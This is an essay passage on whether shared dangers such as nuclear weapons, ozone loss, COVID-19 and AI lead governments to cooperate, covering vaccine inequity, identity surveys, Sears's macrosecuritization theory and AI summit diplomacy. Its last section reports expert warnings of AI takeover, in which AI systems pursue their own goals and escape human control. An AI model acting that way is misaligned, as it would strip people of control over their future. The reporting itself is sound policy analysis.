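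Four months into the vaccine rollout, one person in four in rich countries had received one, compared with about one in 500 in poor countries. By 25 December 2021, 57.4 per cent of people worldwide had received at least one dose, but only 8.3 per cent of those in low-income countries had, according to *A Global Study on the Correlates of Gross Domestic Product*. In high-income countries the share was 75 to 80 per cent. *The devil’s in the detail* cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, an American research group, that vaccine shortages and unequal distribution in 2021 probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

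COVAX still shortened the wait for poor countries, which had often waited a decade or more for earlier vaccines. Ghana received the first COVAX shipment eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had distributed 1.997 billion doses, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic and access to vaccines in Latin America*. It had in effect met its target, but two years late, and supply had exceeded demand since the spring of 2022.

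Gavi and its partners promoted the scheme by appealing to self-interest, with the slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe". This was only partly true. New variants could arise anywhere and spread, as Omicron did at the end of 2021, but a vaccinated Canadian was much safer than an unvaccinated one, whatever happened in other countries. Governments that saw this had a selfish reason to vaccinate their own people first, and their voters would probably have punished them for doing otherwise.

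### Whom to blame

On 23 March 2020 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the parties to every armed conflict to stop fighting so that health workers could reach people. The Security Council did not back him until 1 July. China wanted the resolution to mention the WHO, but the United States, which had accused the organisation of covering up for China and suspended its payments, refused, and the final text did not name it. In 2014, within six weeks of the WHO's emergency declaration, the Council had unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to all fifteen members, but the two strongest, the United States and China, were already quarrelling over trade and technology when it arrived.

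Governments soon quarrelled over where the virus came from. Donald Trump called it "the Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers might have brought it to Wuhan. After Australia called for an independent inquiry, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially for other reasons. A WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021 and complained that it could not see the raw data on early patients. In June 2025 the WHO's expert advisers said that most of the available evidence pointed to infection from animals, but that they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had still not provided information they had requested.

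This is close to what Fagley would have predicted. Both governments accepted that the virus was dangerous, yet within three months each was presenting it as something the other had inflicted on the world. The virus's origin was a genuine question, and it mattered because a government that had let a virus escape would bear some responsibility for millions of deaths, whereas no government could blame a rival in this way for an asteroid.

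### Whether loyalty to humanity grew

Loyalty to the nation helped people follow the rules that slowed the virus. For *National identity predicts public health support during a global pandemic* (2022), Van Bavel, Cichocka and colleagues surveyed 49,968 people in 67 countries in April and May 2020. People who identified more strongly with their nation reported keeping their distance and washing their hands more, and gave more support to measures such as closing bars. In a second study, of 42 countries, Google's location data showed that people cut their movements more where national feeling had been stronger before the pandemic.

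The effect on individuals was small. Each extra point of national identification went with about 0.13 of a point more of each kind of support, on scales from 0 to 10. National identification and two other political attitudes together explained only 5 to 8 per cent of the differences in support between people. Dang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between national identity and public health support*, have since called for reconsidering the link. Even if the link holds, it is evidence that patriots protected their neighbours. Staying at home for the sake of compatriots also protects foreigners, but it requires no loyalty to them.

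Identification with all humanity, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire McFarland and his colleagues devised, predicted much the same behaviour. In *Identifying with all humanity predicts cooperative health behaviors and helpful responding*, Barragan, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) put a short version of the questionnaire online and received 2,537 usable responses from around the world between April and June 2020. They also asked people how likely they were to follow the WHO's advice and gave them four dilemmas. In one, a family of three had ten masks and a hospital urgently needed some. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher on identification with humanity would give up about 12 per cent more masks, or roughly half a mask. Identification with humanity predicted all five answers better than age, education, fear of severe illness or identification with the nation did.

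The respondents were volunteers, and 72 per cent had a university degree. The dilemmas also had little to do with foreigners. They involved a local hospital, a sick stranger by the road, a family without food and a person struggling to breathe in the street. The answers are good evidence that people who care about humanity are helpful, but they do not show whether such people would have sent their country's vaccines abroad.

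Making people identify more with humanity does not necessarily change what they do. *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?* reports two experiments that prompted people to think of themselves as members of humanity. The prompt strengthened participants' sense of a bond with other humans, but it did not make them more concerned about other people or more willing to wear a mask, keep their distance or help.

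Few researchers had measured this loyalty before the pandemic, so few could test whether the pandemic itself raised it. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, a paper mainly about another subject, mentions surveys of 137 Chinese people on 8 January 2020, before the public knew how serious the outbreak was, and of 182 on 14 June. Identification with the nation was clearly stronger in June, but identification with humanity had not changed significantly. The samples were small, and the first lockdowns were over by June, so the surveys could have missed a brief rise in between.

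Polish data make such a rise less likely. Hamer, Boczkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Changes in Ties With People All Over the World*, surveyed the same 762 adults in March, in May or June, and in December 2020. The average score for identification with humanity was 2.91 out of 5 each time, even though fear of the virus dropped noticeably after March. If fear had raised the score in March, the score should have fallen as fear did. More frightened people did identify somewhat more with humanity, which fits Cousins's view, but caring about strangers may have made people more afraid.

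Interviews with another 33 Poles in April 2021 help explain why the average stayed flat. Some had come to believe that all people faced the same troubles, and felt compassion for those in other countries. Others had withdrawn into their country or their household. One man spoke of "a psychological closing of borders in my head", and another person had begun to distrust China.

Where identification with humanity changed later in the pandemic, it fell. Wlodarczyk, Méndez and colleagues (2022), in *Superordinate identities and self-transcendent emotions*, surveyed 179 people in Spain and 224 in Chile in September and November 2020, as the second wave filled Spanish hospitals. Identification scores fell from 3.27 to 3.20 in Spain and from 3.07 to 2.96 in Chile. People felt as close to humanity as before but were less concerned about its troubles. Méndez, Wlodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Self-transcendent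 emotions and global identity in the context of a global threat*, found a similar small fall on a different scale, but apparently among the same Chileans, so the result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

National loyalty rose more clearly, but only temporarily. In *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 23,000 Spaniards how far they felt at one with their country, surveying different people each November for six years. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average was about 2.3 from 2017 to 2019, rose to 2.72 in 2020, then fell to 2.43 in 2021 and 2.21 in 2022. The researchers recruited through students and their acquaintances, so the figures may not hold for Spain as a whole, but they used the same method every year.

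The virus apparently brought Spain together as an enemy does, for about two years, which Fagley would not have expected. Bautista and colleagues found the same rise and fall among Ukrainians, whose feeling of unity with their country jumped in the first month after Russia invaded in 2022 and had declined eight months later, with the enemy still on their territory. Sallust thought that Romans turned against each other when they no longer feared Carthage. These surveys suggest that people may also get used to a danger that is still there.

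### The Pandemic Agreement and the American departure

At the end of 2021 the WHO's members agreed to negotiate a treaty to improve the response to future pandemics. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran. The agreement is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but it explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

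Under the main part of the bargain, countries that find a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, companies that use them would set aside 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make in a pandemic for the WHO to distribute, at least half of it free. Poor countries had reasons to want a written guarantee. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu after a foreign company used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians could not afford. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from the region within days.

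The negotiators left the details of this exchange to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is complete. They missed their first deadline, May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two rival designs under discussion that July, one from the African states and one from the European Union. Both would have the WHO coordinate a network of laboratories and bind companies with contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, what terms others may use them on, and when a company would owe something in return.

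More than 80 countries, many of them African, want standard contracts written into the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum terms and the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer later, when a frightened rich country might be bidding against it. In September the negotiators also failed to agree on which pathogens the system should cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates found the mood calm and saw no reason to rush. But one of the agreement's architects warned that month against losing momentum, according to *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026). The next round ended on 13 November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the target for finishing the annex.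 After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so it still binds no country seven years after the first cases in Wuhan.

The United States will not be among the 60, although COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO, the main body through which countries fight pandemics together. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In the order, he blamed the organisation for mishandling the pandemic and complained that China paid far less than the United States despite its larger population. The WHO lost its biggest funder and cut its budget by about a fifth, although the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent.

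Governments quickly recognized COVID-19 as a shared threat and acted together to some extent, but they refused to share authority. The pandemic temporarily strengthened loyalty to the nation rather than to a world community.

### A danger, but not to survival

Someone who still shares Cousins's hope can object that the pandemic was the wrong test. Eighteen million deaths is about 0.2 per cent of humanity, and most of the victims were old. The realists were writing about a danger that could end civilisation, and people may need to fear a danger that large before they put mankind ahead of their country. The objection has some force, because the pandemic can test only the weaker claim that a serious danger common to everyone draws people together across borders.

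The objection is stronger against Herz. He expected people to transfer their loyalty to mankind once their own state could no longer protect them, but during the pandemic states visibly did protect people. New Zealand closed its borders and had very few deaths for two years. Governments elsewhere paid wages, built hospital wards and bought vaccines. If people give their allegiance to whatever keeps them safe, a rise in national feeling follows from Herz's argument, and his claim about what happens when every state fails remains untested.

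The objection does less to defend Cousins's argument, which depended on how frightened people were. Anders had said that people cannot fear what they cannot picture, but in the spring of 2020 they could picture this danger from television reports of crowded wards and from illness in their own families. Few shared dangers have been so vivid to so many people at once, but identification with humanity did not rise in any of the surveys that tracked it.

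A deadlier virus might not have produced more solidarity. It would have given every government more to gain from working with the others, but also more reason to keep its masks and vaccines at home. In March 2020, when nobody yet knew how many people the virus would kill, governments that had masks mostly kept them.

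## Why shared threats led to joint action in some cases and rivalry in others

In March 2020, governments that were restricting mask exports were still working together to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. They trusted one another no more on ozone than on masks, but the dangers differed, and so did what each government stood to lose by acting.

### Four dangers compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone loss | Climate change | COVID-19 |
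|---|---|---|---|---|
| How visible the harm was | Vivid at Hiroshima and in crises, otherwise out of sight | Easy to picture as a hole and as skin cancer | Slow, and hard to trace to any one emitter | Vivid within weeks |
| Whether anyone knew the threshold | No | No | No, only that thresholds exist | No clear threshold |
| Who gained from causing it | The states that held the weapons | A few chemical companies and their customers | Fuel exporters, and almost everyone who burns fuel | Nobody |
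| How many states had to act | Two at first, nine now | A few producers, then nearly all | All large emitters, then nearly all | Nearly all |
| Whether others could detect cheating | Large missiles yes, hidden warheads no | Yes, from air samples, after some years | Mostly, but few promises are binding | Often not, since governments could hold back data |
| Whether acting weakened a state against its rivals | Yes | No | Somewhat, through energy costs and lost exports | Very little |
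| Highest of the four steps reached | Shared authority, through inspections that have mostly lapsed | Shared authority, narrow but lasting | Joint action, far short of the goal | Joint action, patchy |

Four cases cannot settle which of these features mattered most, but they rule out some simple answers. Governments cooperated less on COVID-19 than on ozone, even though COVID-19 was the easiest of the four threats to picture and Anders thought people fail to act on dangers they cannot picture. Having few parties to persuade did not guarantee success either. Controlling the bomb in 1946 depended mainly on two governments, which took four decades to agree on serious cuts.

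Knowing the threshold for catastrophe led the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games to cooperate, but the ozone treaty succeeded without a known threshold. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it did not need to know how large a cut would be enough. A known threshold matters more for climate change, where each country is tempted to leave emissions cuts to others.

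The nuclear and ozone cases differ most in what a country could gain by cheating, so governments could tolerate slow detection of secret CFC factories but not of hidden bombs. COVID-19 does not fit this explanation, because cooperation would have given no rival a military advantage. But vaccines were scarce, and every dose a government sent abroad made its own people wait longer.

Rivalry also did some damage that scarcity cannot explain. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Jebari and Adler (2025) point out that some countries spread disinformation about foreign vaccines during the pandemic. They cite a Reuters report on a secret Pentagon campaign that aimed to make people afraid of Chinese vaccines and did nothing to protect Americans from the virus.

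### Sears's theory

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, built a general theory around this kind of rivalry. He set it out in a dissertation that he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and died in a fire five months later, before he could turn it into a book.

Sears started from securitization, a concept that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed in the 1990s and that became known as the Copenhagen School's theory. In securitization, someone in a position to be heard declares that something an audience values, usually a nation, is in mortal danger. If the audience agrees, the speaker can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) introduced the term macrosecuritization for attempts to do this on a larger scale.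 *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book on how China has responded to such attempts, gives humanity, civilization and nature as examples of what the speakers want to protect.

The Copenhagen School mostly studied nations because nations can easily present one another as threats, while people who warn of a danger to everyone struggle to find an audience. Fagley made a similar observation in 1946.

Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for states' repeated failure to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. Haydn Belfield's tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) lists the cases Sears classified. The great powers came to agree on the danger of nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter. They did not agree on international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or artificial intelligence.

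His explanation begins with the absence of any world body that could speak and act for humanity, which leaves the decision to the great powers. Within each of them, he thought, two ways of describing a danger compete. "Humanity securitization" presents it as a threat to everyone, and "national securitization" presents it as a threat from a rival or as a chance for a rival to get ahead. When leaders accept the national description, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and the attempt fails. Sears thought three conditions decide which description prevails:

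1. how stable the balance of power among states is;
2. how much power the people promoting each description have at home, and what they stand to gain;
3. what political leaders themselves believe about the danger.

The dissertation tests this on the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. The atomic case fits well because the balance of power was shifting, the American military had great influence, and both Truman's officials and Stalin thought mainly about what the other side would do with the bomb.

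The Biological Weapons Convention, which he counted as a success, is a less clear case. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on it while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. President Richard Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little use for them. Belfield doubts that the convention succeeded at all, because the Soviet Union signed it and then launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspectors. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found in its review of 2025 that the norm against these weapons was strong but that procedural disputes had deadlocked talks on strengthening the convention.

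Rival powers made several other agreements in the same period. Belfield mentions the limits on missile defences, and *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) adds the bans on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed. Neither superpower badly wanted to put weapons in Antarctica, so the agreements are weak evidence that either was concerned for humanity. But they are evidence against any theory in which rivalry alone prevents agreement.

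### Whether rivalry explains failure or restates it

If "consensus" means that the great powers agree to treat a danger as a threat to everyone, then blaming a failure on the lack of consensus comes close to saying that they failed because they didn't agree. Sears inherited part of this problem from securitization theory. Salter, writing about counter-terrorism programmes, observes that the theory has no coherent model of failure because its founders were more interested in how alarms succeed. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva criticizes the theory more broadly for describing a process without fully specifying its causes.

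Sears's three conditions are meant to avoid circular reasoning, since a researcher can measure the balance of power before any negotiation starts. But three cases are too few to separate the effects of three conditions, and leaders' beliefs are very close to the result they are supposed to explain.

Smallpox is an unusually good test of the theory because the rivalry stayed the same while the danger varied. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating the disease worldwide in 1958 and gave well over a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the WHO's campaign from 1967, and the organisation declared the disease gone in 1980. Yet the Soviet Union was also preparing to use smallpox as a weapon. According to a history cited by Jebari and Adler, the Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox.

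The two rivals faced the same virus in the same decades. They cooperated where neither could gain an advantage by holding back, but one of them cheated where it could gain one. Rivalry alone can't explain both results, so the kind of action required must also have mattered.

Nuclear weapons allow the opposite comparison, because the danger stayed the same while the rivalry between Washington and Moscow changed. Arsenals shrank quickly as relations improved, and the limits on them lapsed after relations soured, much as Sears would predict. But Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons before the two governments trusted each other, so his fear of nuclear war may have helped to end the rivalry, rather than the end of the rivalry making disarmament possible.

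Governments struggled to agree on shared dangers even in the 1990s, when rivalry among the great powers was weaker than at any other time since 1945. The United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads, and in 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Governments also agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, but it failed, largely because Americans did not want to pay for it while poorer countries paid nothing.

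The obstacles to climate policy often lie inside countries. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, show how people can present cuts in fossil fuels, rather than warming, as the mortal threat, so that the language of emergency works against climate policy. Russian officials, for example, have treated the move away from fossil fuels as a danger to their economy and as something foreigners want to impose on them. Sears's second condition allows for such domestic politics, but then great-power rivalry is no longer the main explanation for the failure.

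On this evidence, rivalry is a stronger cause of failure when the danger is also a source of power, as nuclear weapons are, than when it gives nobody an advantage. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth would be a clearer test than any case so far, because it would threaten everyone and no country would be to blame for it. If the great powers quarrelled even then, that would strongly support Sears's theory.

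Even an asteroid threat would be an imperfect test of whether shared danger leads to cooperation. Carl Sagan argued in 1994 that a system for deflecting asteroids could increase the risk of extinction unless global institutions could create enough trust, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

### Why known dangers persist

Rivalry also does not easily explain why governments keep a dangerous technology after relations improve. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why they keep nuclear weapons. Its author's online summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, names two causes.

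Timing is one factor. In 1945 people disagreed about whether atomic bombs threatened all humanity and whether they called for extraordinary measures. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on the weapons. This illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control while its effects are unclear and hard to control once they are known.

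The other cause is that deterrence gives people benefits now and leaves most of the risk for later. Many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, although a war fought with them would be far worse. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. The chance is then about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term and 63 per cent over a century, so a president may reasonably spend the term on other problems.

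Each president can make the same calculation, so nobody ever has a pressing reason to change course. Surveys fit this account. Many Americans and Russians have thought a nuclear war quite likely to kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that Americans saw it as a worry for the distant future and felt they could do nothing about it.

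Rendall's *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* turns this into a moral objection. If deterrence works as its defenders say, it makes people alive today less likely to die in a war but leaves later generations to suffer the war that eventually comes.

Entrenchment helps explain why the United States and Russia kept so many weapons in the 1990s, when they had much less to fear from each other. It is a weaker explanation where a replacement exists. CFCs had been in use for more than forty years when chemists discovered the danger, and whole industries depended on them. Governments still got rid of nearly all of them once companies could sell substitutes, but nobody has found a comparable substitute for deterrence.

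Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, trace the obstacle to how officials think about time. Modern states assume an endless future. Saying that a danger could end humanity implies that this future may be short, which calls the system of sovereign states into question. Officials within that system therefore tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this habit in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

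In an earlier article, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) argued that neither view of time is stable in a world of nuclear states. If people come to believe that their time is limited, they will move towards some authority above the states, but if they go on believing that it is endless, they will underrate the danger and make nuclear war more likely.

The idea fits official language about "managing" nuclear risk quite well. But it applies equally to every global danger, so it doesn't easily explain why governments dealt with ozone depletion and failed on climate change over roughly the same years. The ozone negotiators compared costs with benefits and wrote trade rules, without having to persuade anyone that humanity was running out of time. Ozone was the most successful of the four cases and needed the fewest extraordinary measures, which suggests that macrosecuritization is not always the right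 goal.

Lewis-Jones sees identity as the obstacle. He argues that governments may value "ontological security", a stable sense of who one is, more than physical safety. Deterrence gives a nuclear power a familiar enemy and role, both of which it would lose by disarming. He borrows the point from the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, who wrote that conflict "may benefit a state's identity even as it threatens its body".

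Lewis-Jones offers this to explain why leaders who agree that nuclear war cannot be won still prepare for one. He cites a war game in which American researchers simulated a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan fifteen times. Three of the games ended in a large nuclear exchange.

His explanation is hard to distinguish from simple fear of the enemy, because both predict that governments will keep their weapons. South Africa, which built six atomic bombs and dismantled them around 1990, is one of the few cases that might help tell them apart. But fear had diminished as Soviet-backed forces left neighbouring Angola, and the country's idea of itself was changing as white rule ended, so the case supports both explanations.

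### Whether destructive war leads to a world state

All these accounts explain why states fail to unite. Wendt, whose definition of a world state Craig uses, argued in 2003 that they will eventually succeed, probably within about 200 years. According to Jebari and Adler's summary, he reasons that war becomes more destructive as weapons improve, which gives states a growing reason to accept a common power. But he thinks people also want recognition as equals with rights of their own, and will sometimes risk their safety to get it.

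The process then runs roughly like this:

1. States that refuse to recognise each other fight, and the cost of fighting rises.
2. They come to accept each other's right to exist, so their wars become more limited.
3. A few states still break the rules, so the rest combine to defend one another.
4. Any state can still withdraw its recognition, so nobody's standing is secure.
5. Only a world state with a monopoly of legitimate force can make recognition permanent.

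On this view, unequal recognition cannot last because the weaker side keeps struggling and the stronger side gets little satisfaction from the respect of people it looks down on.

A major advantage of Wendt's theory over Cousins's hope is that it is consistent with Niebuhr's objection that peoples do not form a community because they fear each other. In Wendt's account, fear brings states together, but their loyalty comes from being treated as equals. But the evidence since 1945 is mixed at best. The great powers have avoided fighting each other directly, as Wendt would expect, though deterrence may have removed much of the pressure that was supposed to push them further. In 2026 the United States and Russia had fewer agreements limiting their weapons than in 1990.

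Wendt's timetable is also a problem, because if the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one during his two centuries would be about 87 per cent. Another scholar, Shannon, objected that calling a world state inevitable draws attention away from what people would have to do to create it. Deudney, quoted by Lewis-Jones, thinks states are far more likely to agree to verified cuts in weapons than to hand a central body decisive military power. The nuclear record so far supports Deudney's view, since governments rejected the authority Baruch proposed in 1946 but accepted inspectors in 1987.

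Jebari and Adler place Wendt among several theorists who predict a "world system of governance", meaning institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with accepted authority and make cooperation easier. It need not be a single state. Some realists expect nuclear weapons to force such a system on the world, while liberals expect it to grow out of trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy. Jebari and Adler note that world trade rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, and list new bodies such as the International Criminal Court. They think the system would probably emerge within a few centuries if these trends continue.

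The philosopher David Thorstad doubted that unity would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. He argued that the American government already has 4.2 per cent of humanity to protect, so a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler answer that most of the benefit would come from ending arms races, not from rulers caring more about extinction.

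That is a good reply to Thorstad, but the prediction itself is weaker. The theories they review differ on what causes unity, and some require conditions that show no sign of arriving, such as democracy in every great power. The realist John Mearsheimer, whose objections they discuss, thinks strong states will never submit to institutions that other strong states can use against them. The criminal court is a poor example of growing authority, since the United States, China and Russia do not belong to it. If the liberals are right, trade and law will unite the world, and fear will contribute little.

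### Who speaks for humanity

Sears wanted governments to adopt "existential security", a policy aimed at the survival of mankind. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that the policy could be dangerous even if it succeeded. The word "humanity" suggests one group with one interest, but some people are far more exposed to global dangers than others, and some have done far more to cause them. Europeans also have a long history of violence in the name of civilization, often against people they did not consider fully human. Whoever defines humanity and declares the emergency gains a great deal of power, and Hobson and Corry expect that power to go to those who already have most of it.

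They are especially worried about treating distant risks as immediate threats. An approaching army is a limited threat that calls for a limited response, but almost anything could contribute to a possible future catastrophe. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), which holds that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilization. Preventing this could require surveillance of everyone in the world. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival* (2025), a conference paper more sympathetic to Sears, also accepts that his policy would have significant drawbacks.

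Sears took the criticism seriously. In a message that Belfield quotes, he asked who defines humanity "and for what ends", and admitted to "papering-over difference" in his own work.

The objection is strongest against a common authority that a few powerful states control. Gromyko's suspicion of the Baruch Plan was a version of this objection, although he was defending a dictatorship's freedom to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example, since five states with nuclear weapons appeal to everyone's safety when they insist that other states must not have them.

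But the argument also applies today, because nine governments hold weapons that could kill people in every other country and did not ask those people's permission. The ozone treaty is a partial answer, since India and China joined it only after poor countries won an equal say over its fund.

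## How governments and publics have responded to warnings of AI catastrophe

No government had yet called an international summit on artificial intelligence when Sears counted it among the dangers that the great powers had failed to treat as a threat to everyone. In November 2022, soon after he defended his dissertation, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the program that introduced most people to modern AI. Governments have since signed a series of declarations, the United Nations has set up a scientific panel, and Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, while the US government has worked hard to stop China from catching up in AI.

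### What people fear, and who disagrees

An AI catastrophe would be mass death or a permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. People could cause one by misusing the technology, for example to design a virus. AI systems could also cause one by pursuing their own aims, and the starkest warnings of 2026 were about this.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton admitted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared the task to a small child supervising a very tough adult.

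The lecturer, Paul Christiano, had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He is a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development went on as fast as possible, he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip". On a podcast a few days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

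These figures are one expert's judgment, since there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. Other experts think they are far too high. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, has called talk of AI threatening human existence "complete B.S." The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. These results count against doubts about the systems' ability, but less against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mostly about how slowly institutions hand over power.

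The most important doubter is Trump, who, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and agreed that many of the risks were international and best met by cooperation. The signatories promised to go on meeting and to support shared research, but they did not promise to limit anything. The summit led to a series of reports by an international group of scientists under the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

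The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, is still the clearest statement about AI catastrophe that both the United States and China have signed. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made voluntary safety commitments. Governments there also signed a statement agreeing to work on defining the thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. China attended but did not sign it.

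The positions were reversed at the Paris summit of February 2025, where about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, that the text did too little about national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance. China's signature means less than it might seem to, because the text contained little about catastrophe and so required nothing from a government worried about one.

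India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States, China and Britain endorsed its declaration, along with more than eighty other countries and international organisations. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration had three times as many signatories as the one at Bletchley, but it gave little space to catastrophe, which had been the Bletchley text's central concern.

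The United Nations has moved more slowly but gone a little further. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of forty scientists to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the Dialogue's first full session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and the panel may not consider military uses. The design resembles that of climate diplomacy, which also has a scientific advisory body and an annual meeting. But when the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States, which has the leading AI companies, voted against them. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favour.

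Governments have made binding rules on AI only among countries that already share institutions. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models, including American companies that sell there, must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights and democracy and excludes national defence.

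### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI, so an agreement between them would matter more than any summit. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a first step in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

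Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

The United States and China got further at the White House in September. The seventh of the eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives China's list, is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published its own version that weekend. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House version uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence", and claims that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese list still calls it AI. But both governments committed in writing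 to the dialogue and the channel, which is the firmest step they have taken on AI.

However, the commitments lack detail. Some observers have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

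US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled much of the negotiation, said on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, and rivals can do it without much trust. He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

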